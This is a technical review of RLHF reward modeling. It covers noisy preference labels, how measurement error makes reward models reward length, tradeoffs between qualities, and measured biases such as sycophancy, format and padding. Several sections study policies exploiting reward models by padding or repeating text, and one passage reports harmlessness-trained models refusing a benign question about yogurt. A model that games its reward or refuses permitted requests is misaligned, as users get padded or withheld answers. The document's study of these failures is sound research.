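Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so researchers have to estimate noise without repeated ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a model trained on the rest of the data assigns a low probability. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF (human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic) and 47.8% in SHP (which uses votes on Reddit posts).

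These percentages are hard to compare. Pan and colleagues give each response its own label, but in HH-RLHF raters only chose the better of two responses. A good response that lost to a better one can therefore look mislabelled even if the rater chose correctly. UltraFeedback's labels could also be inaccurate despite its low figure. If GPT-4 always gave higher scores to confident answers, its labels would be easy to predict, and the program would flag few of them.

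Cleaner data seem to produce better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets and tested it on difficult chat comparisons. It ranked 80% of the pairs correctly after training on HelpSteer2, 60% after HelpSteer and 55% after HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so noise may not explain the whole gap. The test measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether noise changed which qualities the models reward.

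Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to reconcile with any stable preference.

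They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Where two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. (The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms, 36%, is less informative, since it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other.)

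Some raters were probably inattentive, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks. They also find that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and that removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would improve a reward model, and they accept that many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one record stable preferences.

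### Noise that lowers every price

Noise in raters' judgments of one quality can lower the weight a reward model gives to other qualities too. Suppose that raters value accuracy and clear formatting, judge formatting exactly, misjudge accuracy at random, and trust their impression of accuracy completely. The value they see in a response is then its accuracy plus its formatting plus a random error. The error makes their choices more random, even between responses that differ only in formatting, so a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices learns a lower weight for both qualities.

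For example, let one unit of either quality add a point to a response's true score, and let the error in judging each response have a standard deviation of 1. Both prices then fall by about a quarter. The ratio between them stays the same, so a developer could undo the effect by also cutting $\beta$ by a quarter. In the terms of the multitask model, this noise weakens optimisation pressure without redirecting it. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the reduced prices but would not restore them. (If a developer instead fits the reward model to numerical ratings by linear regression, independent errors in the ratings average out and the prices don't shrink at all.)

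The result depends on rating errors being unrelated to the response's content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar point about raters who work under stress. If raters' moods vary independently around a stable judgement, the effect resembles ordinary label noise. If harsh working conditions push many of them toward, say, more comforting answers, averaging does not remove the shift, and the learned reward for comfort rises. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data showing that it happens. The same reasoning applies to raters without an opinion. If they choose at random, the learned rewards for all qualities shrink, but if they pick the longer answer, they add directly to the reward for length.

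### Noise that shifts prices

Relative prices also change if the reward model itself reads a quality poorly. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $\ell$ its length, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $c$ be the correlation between them. Raters judge quality perfectly and don't care about length, so the true weights are 1 and 0. But the reward model has only a noisy reading of quality, $z = q + \eta$, where the error $\eta$ is independent of everything else and has variance $\nu$. It reads length exactly. Linear regression of the ratings on $z$ and $\ell$ gives weights $b_z$ and $b_\ell$ that satisfy

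$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+\nu & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_z \\ b_\ell \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left holds the variances and covariance of the two readings, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with the ratings. The solution is

$$b_z = \frac{1-c^2}{1+\nu-c^2}, \qquad b_\ell = \frac{c\,\nu}{1+\nu-c^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as quality in the reading ($\nu = 1$), the weights are $0.75/1.75 \approx 0.43$ on the reading and $0.5/1.75 \approx 0.29$ on length. The reward model rewards length, although no rater values it, because longer answers tend to be better and length therefore helps predict the part of quality that the noisy reading misses. If longer answers tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, the weight on length would be −0.29 and the reward model would penalise it.

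The next table shows how the change in regression weights should affect a policy. It applies the covariance formulas of the KL version to this reward model and assumes that the policy's responses have the same statistics as the rated responses. Reliability is that of the reward model's reading, $1/(1+\nu)$. Changes in quality and length are in standard deviations.

| Reliability of the reading | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Quality, $\beta=1$ | Length, $\beta=1$ | Quality, 0.5 nats | Length, 0.5 nats |
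|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.22 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | +0.57 | +0.50 | +0.76 | +0.66 |
| 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.40 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.64 | +0.78 |

The first half of the noise prediction, that true quality improves less when the reading is noisier, holds in both comparisons. The second half, that qualities read with less noise gain more, holds only at equal KL divergence. At a fixed $\beta$, length grows by 0.50 in every row. Regression chooses weights that make its errors uncorrelated with length, so the reward covaries with length exactly as true quality does, however noisy the reading is. An experimenter who added noise, kept $\beta$ fixed and found no extra length could wrongly conclude that the noise had not changed the weight on length.

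The reward for length matters more once the policy's responses stop resembling those people rated. Suppose the policy learns to pad its answers, so that length and quality are no longer correlated among them. If quality is measured exactly, extra length adds nothing to the reward and length stops growing. If quality is measured with a reliability of 0.50, each extra unit of length still adds 0.29 to the reward, and at $\beta = 1$ the next small step of training moves length at about two thirds the rate of quality. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this causal failure, and the regression predicts how strong the incentive to pad will be.

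Raters can produce the same weights even when the reward model has no fault. A rater who can't check the facts in an answer may partly distrust her own impression and take length as a sign of care. If she combines the two as well as possible, she also gives her impression a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.29. A reward model that measures quality perfectly will then learn these weights from her choices. A more capable reward model would help if the original model measures quality poorly, but it would only reproduce a rater's reliance on length more faithfully. To reduce that reliance, raters need more time or a way to check facts.

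The regression gives less weight to a noisily measured quality, much as Holmström and Milgrom's employer pays less for one, but in the regression the effect doesn't depend on risk aversion. Unlike the employer, the regression also shifts some of the weight to a quality that has no value of its own.

### Reliability and what RLHF inflates

Agreement between raters seems to be a poor guide to how well a reward model measures each quality. If rater disagreement determined what RLHF rewards, the HelpSteer2 figures would suggest that RLHF improves correctness most and coherence least. But people usually complain that RLHF makes answers too long, too flattering or too sure of themselves, and few complain that it makes models incoherent. The high average for coherence explains only part of this mismatch, because it leaves little room for improvement.

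Length is the clearest example. A single rater's reliability for verbosity is only 0.44, perhaps because people disagree about how much detail is too much. But a reward model can reward length without any standard for how much is too much. The number of tokens is an exact quantity, and a model that processes every token may be able to estimate it very closely. The reverse is likely for facts. Raters agree fairly well about correctness, while neither of the reward models in the Qwen and Llama experiment could check a fact. Ranking qualities by how exactly a reward model measures them would probably put length and formatting near the top and factual accuracy near the bottom. That ranking fits the complaints much better, but nobody can obtain it from a rating dataset alone.

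A reward model's errors, unlike a tired rater's, are also repeatable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded the prompts in HelpSteer2 and found that seven reward models gave nearly the same scores, with reliabilities between 0.95 and 0.99. A reward model can thus be highly consistent and still measure quality inaccurately, and a policy can learn to exploit its repeated errors.

Agreement between raters can also reflect a shared mistake, such as taking a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Scores for different qualities can agree because of a rater's general impression. In HelpSteer2, the same person gives all five scores, and someone who likes an answer may raise its score for coherence or correctness without examining either. This halo effect could explain why the scores for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, but they could also correlate because wrong answers are unhelpful.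 To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask different people to rate each quality, or check correctness against a reference work.

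## Which response qualities rise together and which trade off

In the multitask model, rewarding one quality harms an unrewarded one only if the two are substitutes. Under a KL penalty, two qualities are substitutes if they trade off among the language model's own answers, and complements if they rise together. To predict the harm, a developer has to find out how the two are related before training. The rating datasets give a first estimate of this.

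### Correlations in the rating datasets

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia report how strongly each quality in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 correlates with helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, add a conflict rate for HelpSteer. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, leave out ties, and count how often one answer is more helpful while the other scores higher on a second quality.

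| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Conflict rate, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.7% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 6.7% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 22.6% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 20.2% |

Every correlation is positive, and every conflict rate is far below the 50% that unrelated qualities would produce. UltraFeedback looks similar, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.70 and conflict rates of 16% to 19% for honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The only negative correlation is in Open Assistant, an older dataset, between humour and overall quality (−0.10). Because of the halo effect, these figures probably overstate how much the qualities agree.

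Helpfulness is also the overall judgment of a response, and the correlations of two other qualities with it are weak evidence of how those qualities relate to each other. In HelpSteer2, the correlations of correctness and verbosity with helpfulness are consistent with any correlation between correctness and verbosity from −0.28 to +0.39. A developer who wants to know whether longer answers are more correct has to compute that correlation directly.

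HelpSteer's answers come from a single model, as the theory requires. HelpSteer2 pairs answers from different sources, so a correlation there may arise partly because better models write differently from weaker ones.

### Why the prompt has to stay fixed

A policy has no control over which prompts it receives. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the response that best-of-n selects. It doesn't change the KL-optimal policy either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Score differences between prompts therefore don't affect what training rewards, but they do affect a correlation computed over a whole dataset.

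Suppose a model writes two equally likely answers to each of two questions.

| Question | Answer | Words | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Shorter | 50 | 90% |
| Easy | Longer | 100 | 95% |
| Hard | Shorter | 300 | 50% |
| Hard | Longer | 350 | 55% |

For each question, the longer answer is the more accurate one, so a reward for length raises accuracy even though length and accuracy correlate at −0.95 across the four answers. The correlation is negative only because the hard question gets longer answers. If the reward is 0.02 per word and $\beta = 1$, the KL-optimal policy gives the longer answer with a probability of 73% instead of 50%, and average accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points on each question.

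The same problem may occur in real data. Tsoi and Dönmez fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer, had it answer each of 400 prompts once, and scored the answers with a reward model. Across prompts, verbosity and helpfulness correlated at −0.16. But in the human ratings, the more verbose of two answers to the same prompt was also the more helpful one 77% of the time. Comparing across prompts rather than within them may not explain this difference, because the answers and scorers were also different.

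Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, but only about 2% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 correlations in the table therefore mostly reflect differences between answers to the same prompt.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) finds that fluency, factuality and helpfulness rise together and that safety is only weakly related to which model people choose. But it first averages each participant's ratings over all their conversations, so its correlations describe differences between people.

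### Length and factual accuracy

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied only the length of answers to the same questions. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, each in about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. A program split every answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google Search. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 89% of a sample of 786 claims.

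The share of correct claims in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. By this measure, length and accuracy are weak substitutes.

The researchers also tested whether early errors caused later ones. They altered dates and other details in the biography's first sentence, which cut its accuracy from 97% to 83%, but the sentences after it stayed about 91% correct. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use doubtful ones.

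The relationship between length and accuracy changes from negative to positive if "accuracy" means how much correct information a reader gets. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many false ones. HelpSteer's correctness scores also depend on completeness, so they could rise with length while the share of true claims fell. An experimenter has to choose one of these measures before predicting whether accuracy will rise or fall with length.

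GPT-4o also wrote at length because the researchers told it to. The covariance prediction is about answers to an unchanged prompt, where one answer may be longer than another because the model happened to recall more.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

People most often describe helpfulness and harmlessness as the pair that trades off, and labels from the standard datasets support that description. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports that the two labels favour different answers in more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset built around harmful requests. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored answers from a model not yet optimised for either quality. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ordered only 26% of answer pairs the same way, and their scores had a rank correlation of about −0.65 on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF.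 Those correlations were computed across a whole test set, so differences between prompts may explain part of them.

Training runs are weaker evidence of the conflict than they appear. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with a weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness. As $w$ went from 0 to 1, the helpfulness score rose from −2.2 to 8.5 and the harm score from −2.4 to 13.2. But the weights add up to one, so every increase in the reward for helpfulness also cut the reward for harmlessness. Two unrelated qualities would show a similar pattern. With unit variances and $\beta = 1$, one would rise by $w$ and the other by $1-w$. To show that two qualities are substitutes, an experimenter has to raise the weight on one and hold the other weight fixed.

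Other results point to a milder conflict:

- *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each objective as a direction in a model's parameters. The two directions have a moderately positive similarity, and combining them costs little of either quality.
- *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one objective after another. Performance degraded partially on HH-RLHF, where the two objectives also come with different prompts, but harmlessness stayed stable on PKU-SafeRLHF.
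- *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that some training methods reach over 94% on safety but stay below 71% on helpfulness, while its own method reaches 96.5% and 79.1%. Some of the apparent trade-off was therefore a shortcoming of the methods.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the prompts. If someone asks how to build a bomb, a detailed answer is more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so helpfulness and harmlessness are substitutes. If someone asks about the health benefits of yogurt, nearly every answer is harmless, so harmlessness barely varies and its covariance with helpfulness is close to zero. The average covariance therefore depends on the share of requests that are dangerous. If the covariance is −0.5 on dangerous requests and zero on the rest, the average is −0.5 in a dataset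 of only dangerous requests, but −0.025 when they make up 5% of the traffic.

After training on HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues' models refused questions such as one about yogurt when told to put harmlessness first. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high harmlessness scores, but a second reward model, kept out of training, gave them low ones. By the second reward model's scores, refusing made the answers both less helpful and less harmless, so whether the two qualities traded off or fell together depended on which reward model scored the answers.

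### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among the claims it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are true. The relation between confidence and calibration has no single sign, as a short calculation shows. Let $c$ be the confidence that a model states and $p$ the probability that it is right. Scoring each claim by the squared gap between $c$ and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) gives an average penalty of

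$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on confidence, so confidence affects the penalty only through the distance between $c$ and $p$. If the model is right 70% of the time, raising its confidence from 50% to 70% lowers the penalty from 0.25 to 0.21, and raising it further to 90% brings the penalty back to 0.25. Confidence and calibration are therefore complements when the model is underconfident and substitutes when it is overconfident.

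The Qwen and Llama experiment shows that more confidence can either worsen or improve calibration, although it did not record stated probabilities. Any added confidence made calibration worse for the models that described fictional laws, because no specific answer could be right. More confidence would have improved calibration for the models that declined ordinary questions, wherever they knew the answer.

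TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a reward that weighted correctness most heavily, and the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. When they trained the same starting model directly on HelpSteer2's preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model, the score rose to 0.63. They suspect the score fell in the first run because its prompts included few multiple-choice questions. They could not have predicted which way the score would move from the close correlation between rated correctness and helpfulness.

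### How the sign can reverse during training

A reversal needs neither a new prompt nor a new scorer, because training changes the answers over which the covariance is taken. Suppose that a reward model pays for length alone, and that the length $\ell$ of the reference policy's answers to some prompt is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let true quality be

$$q = \ell - \tfrac14\ell^2,$$

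so that extra detail helps at first and then does damage. With a price of 1 per unit of length and $s = 1/\beta$, the KL-optimal policy keeps the standard deviation of length at 1 and moves its mean to $s$. Average quality changes by $s - s^2/4$. The covariance of length and quality among the policy's current answers is the slope of that curve, $1 - s/2$.

| $s = 1/\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Covariance of length and quality | Change in quality |
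|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | −1.0 | 0 |

Length and quality are complements early in training and substitutes later. True quality therefore rises and then falls while the reward keeps climbing, even though the reward's weight on length stays constant and the reward contains no noise. Extremal Goodhart predicts the same curve, but the covariance between quality and reward gives developers a way to anticipate the peak. They can sample several answers per prompt at intervals during training, and quality should peak when this covariance reaches zero.

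Tsoi and Dönmez's results resemble the first half of this curve. They trained one model toward longer answers and another toward shorter ones, each with 10% of the weight on helpfulness. They generated answers twice, the second time with a setting that suppresses repetition. A reward model scored the helpfulness of each set.

| Model | Words | Helpfulness | Words, repetition suppressed | Helpfulness, repetition suppressed |
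|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward shorter answers | 41 | 0.573 | 33 | 0.537 |
| Reference | 202 | 0.621 | 88 | 0.600 |
| Trained toward longer answers | 528 | 0.618 | 210 | 0.652 |

With ordinary decoding, helpfulness rose as answers lengthened from 41 to 202 words, then stopped rising. About 85% of the longest answers repeated a four-word sequence, so much of the added length contained nothing new. With repetition suppressed, the model trained to write longer answers averaged 210 words and scored better than the reference. Each result comes from a single training run.

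In the UltraFeedback runs, truthfulness and helpfulness scores correlated at 0.81 across prompts before training. After training on both, with repetition suppressed, helpfulness rose from 0.44 to about 0.55, but truthfulness fell from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574. Answers were longer when helpfulness had more weight, and truthfulness was lowest where answers were longest. This could happen if the correlation turned negative as answers grew longer, but also if it had never held among different answers to the same prompt.

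Reversal also complicates the muting prediction. In the worked example, halving the reward for length at $s = 1$ lowers the gain in quality from 0.75 to 0.44, because quality was still rising at that point. Halving it at $s = 4$ raises the gain from 0 to 1. Covariances measured under the reference policy correctly predict the first result but not the second. If a model has already trained for a long time, the experimenter has to measure the covariances again on that model's own answers before changing the reward.

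## Tests of what reward models pay for

The multitask model needs both the covariances among a policy's answers and the amount by which each quality changes the reward. A reward model doesn't come with a list of these amounts, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

### How rewriting measures a price

The obvious experiment is to have a language model rewrite an answer with more of some feature and see how the score changes. But the rewriter also changes other things. It may correct spelling, smooth sentences and add its own habits of phrasing, and the reward model may pay for those too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite $y^{+}$ adds the feature and the second, $y^{-}$, takes it out again. The estimated price is the average of

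$$r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}),$$

and the original answer drops out of the comparison.

Suppose the original scores 2.0, the rewriter's polish adds 0.8 and the feature adds 0.3. The first rewrite has both and scores 3.1, so comparing it with the original would put the feature's effect at 1.1. The second rewrite removes the feature but keeps the polish and scores 2.8, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.3. This works only if the second rewrite adds no further polish and the polish adds the same amount with and without the feature.

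A plain correlation between scores and a feature measures something else. If the reward is linear in the qualities, regressing it on quality $j$ alone gives the slope

$$p_j + \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_i, q_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(q_j)}.$$

If a reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, its reward regressed on length alone still has a slope of 0.5 when the two qualities have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Forecasting early training with the covariance prediction requires this slope, measured among the reference policy's answers to one prompt. But the slope doesn't show what will happen when a developer changes a weight, or when the policy learns to write longer answers that are no more accurate.

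Wang and Huang suggest differentiating the reward model instead. Text comes in whole words, so the reward can be differentiated only with respect to the numbers that represent the text inside the network. A small change in those numbers usually doesn't correspond to any text a person could write, and researchers still have to find which direction corresponds to longer text. Rewriting uses real texts, but it measures the effect of a large change rather than a one-unit increase.

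### Five features, people and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. Three people and four reward models then judged each pair. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset.

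The main measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins, regardless of the margin. The table also gives the share of pairs on which the reward models and the human majority disagreed, which the researchers call miscalibration.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Disagreement | Unanimous human verdicts | Correlation with preference in the training labels |
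|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 42% | Positive, but weaker than in the new judgements |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% | 16% | Close to the new judgements |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 32% | Positive, unlike in the new judgements |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% | 22% | Close to the new judgements |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 57% | Close to the new judgements |

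(The limit for length follows from the average disagreement over the five features, 39.4%. The unanimity figures follow from the published agreement rates, which count a two-to-one verdict as two thirds.)

The disagreement column is best compared with the disagreement expected by chance. People and reward models both nearly always favoured the structured answer, so independent verdicts would have differed on only 19% of those pairs. For jargon, independent verdicts at the observed rates would have differed on 49% of pairs. People and reward models actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models matched people's verdicts on individual pairs no better than chance.

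The average correlation between feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The human average combines large preferences in both directions. When two answers differ only in whether they have a feature, and their order is random, the correlation is twice the skew, minus one. By this formula, people's correlations are about +0.79 for structure and −0.58 for jargon.

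The training labels explain some of these effects on reward. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. But length and vagueness were related to the labels much as they were to the new judgements, so raw correlations in the labels don't explain why reward models favoured padded and vague answers more than people did. Each effect on reward is measured with the other features held fixed, so it can differ from the raw correlation, even in sign.

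Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These general-purpose models favoured the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges would therefore risk rewarding flattery, which the human choices in this study don't support.

The rewriting was imperfect. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about exercise adds jogging, a duration of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so its score may partly reward detail and technical language. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing sycophancy where the one for removing structure should be, probably through a copying error.

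### Whether noisy judgements explain the gaps

These results don't match a simple reading of the noise prediction, which suggests that reward models should depart furthest from people where people's own judgements are least consistent. Raters were least consistent about length and sycophancy. (Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or less often if they could also call a tie, as these raters could.) But the reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. The gap in skew between reward models and people was about 26 points for both length and jargon, although raters agreed more often about jargon. The gap was probably largest for vagueness, the feature on which raters agreed most.

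Five features are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is uneven because the judges differed. Paid online participants judged four of the features, but the vagueness pairs required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. Their knowledge of the field and of the study's aims probably both raised their agreement.

The simple reading also has a problem, because raters' consistency about padded answers is weak evidence of how accurately a reward model measures substance. That accuracy matters because, in the regression model, a reward model over-rewards a surface feature when it mismeasures some other quality that people value and that tends to accompany the feature. An expert may see at once that a broad technical overview has no substance, while an ordinary rater mistakes it for a thorough answer. If ordinary raters had labelled the training data,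 the labels could be noisy even if experts agreed closely about vagueness. The training labels are some evidence against this explanation, though, because they related to vagueness much as the experts' choices did. A proper test would need repeated labels from the people who rated the training data and an independent check of substance.

### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about some of these biases for years and have tried to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see which biases remained. Four were recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

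For length they used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. If a reward model pays nothing for length, it should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions. The older model could not tell right from wrong at ordinary lengths, but it often ranked the padded correct answer higher. Several newer models had the opposite fault. Padding a correct answer made them more likely to rank the wrong one above it. Developers had curated the training data to remove the reward for verbosity, and seem to have ended up with a negative price instead of zero. (The researchers padded each answer once and didn't rewrite it back, so some of the penalty may come from the rewriter's other changes.)

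Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that overcorrected, gives a correct answer a lower score when it is made longer in the controlled test. Yet across the answers in RewardBench 2, its scores correlate at +0.27 with length. That correlation is misleading as evidence that the model rewards length, because it pools different prompts and longer answers may also contain more of something else that the model rewards.

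All five models scored an answer lower when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of it, even when the answer was wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried this hedge and the wrong one didn't. In another test, the researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label scored best. The last column of the next table shows how closely that label tracked correctness. The other columns show how often each model favoured an answer that the user had suggested, on questions it ranked correctly without the suggestion.

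| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline. The two with eight billion parameters differ mainly in their underlying language model, but the Qwen-based one is less swayed by a user's mistake and the Llama-based one matches confidence to correctness better. How much a reward model rewards each quality therefore depends partly on the underlying model and not only on the preference data. This fits the experiment on fictional laws, where reward models built on Qwen and Llama led to opposite faults, although that experiment used different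 reward models.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove individual biases from inside the network. They averaged its final internal state over examples with a feature, subtracted the average over examples without it, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction $u$. If the score is a linear function $w^{\top}h$ of the state $h$, as it is in most reward models, removing the part of $h$ along $u$ lowers the score by $(w^{\top}u)(u^{\top}h)$. The factor $w^{\top}u$ is the change in score per unit of movement along $u$. The correction reduced biases related to length and stated doubt and, in several models, a bias related to an option's position in a list.

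It did not work for sycophancy. Whatever reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. People value agreement only when the user is correct, so any scheme that gives each feature a fixed reward will misjudge agreement for one group or the other.

The last bias they report is a correlation between an answer's reward and how typical the answer is of a particular language model compared with other models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Few people would think to look for this bias, and rewriting experiments can measure a feature's effect on reward only if somebody has thought to vary that feature.

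### How a little data can set a price

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. They also found that they could give a reward model a significant format bias by adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of its training data.

The Bradley–Terry model suggests why. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 training pairs compare an answer with emojis to one without, that the answer with emojis wins in 76 of them, and that the answers don't otherwise differ systematically. The fitted reward for emojis is then $\log(76/4)$, or about 2.9 points. The other 9,920 pairs don't affect this estimate, because both of their answers have emojis or neither does. On a test set with the same mix, an error in the emoji reward, however large, could affect the ranking of only 0.8% of pairs.

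The researchers also found that best-of-n and repeated rounds of preference training easily exploited format biases. They say this is because changing the format is usually easier than improving the content. In the multitask model, this explanation concerns the effort needed to produce a quality, not the reward it earns.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

If giving a feature the wrong weight can reduce a reward model's accuracy so little, correcting the weight shouldn't change accuracy much either. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together cut the skew for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. When Fein and colleagues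 removed the length direction from their five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The geometry of prices explains this more generally. Let $v$ list the true value of each quality, $p$ the reward model's prices, and $V$ the covariances of the qualities among responses to the same prompt. If the qualities are jointly normal and the reward is linear in them, then

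$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{v^{\top}V p}{\sqrt{(v^{\top}V v)(p^{\top}V p)}}.$$

This is the angle in Budde's measure of congruity, with $V$ replacing the response matrix. Accuracy shows how far the prices point away from the true values, but not in which direction.

Suppose people value only correctness, but responses also vary in confident detail and displays of diligence, and these three attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A reward model that gives them weights of 1, 0.74 and 0, in that order, has an accuracy of about 80%, and so does one with weights of 1, 0 and 0.74. The first leads the policy to add confident detail, and the second leads it to add displays of diligence. Changing the first model's weight on confident detail to −0.74 would give the same accuracy, but the policy would become less specific.

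Accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to correctness and 1 to an uncorrelated, worthless feature. If the feature has a variance of 0.04 among the test responses, compared with 1 for correctness, accuracy is 94%. If the feature comes to vary as much as correctness in a policy's responses, accuracy on those responses drops to 75%, although the weights have not changed. Doubling every weight leaves accuracy unchanged but doubles the optimisation pressure at a given $\beta$.

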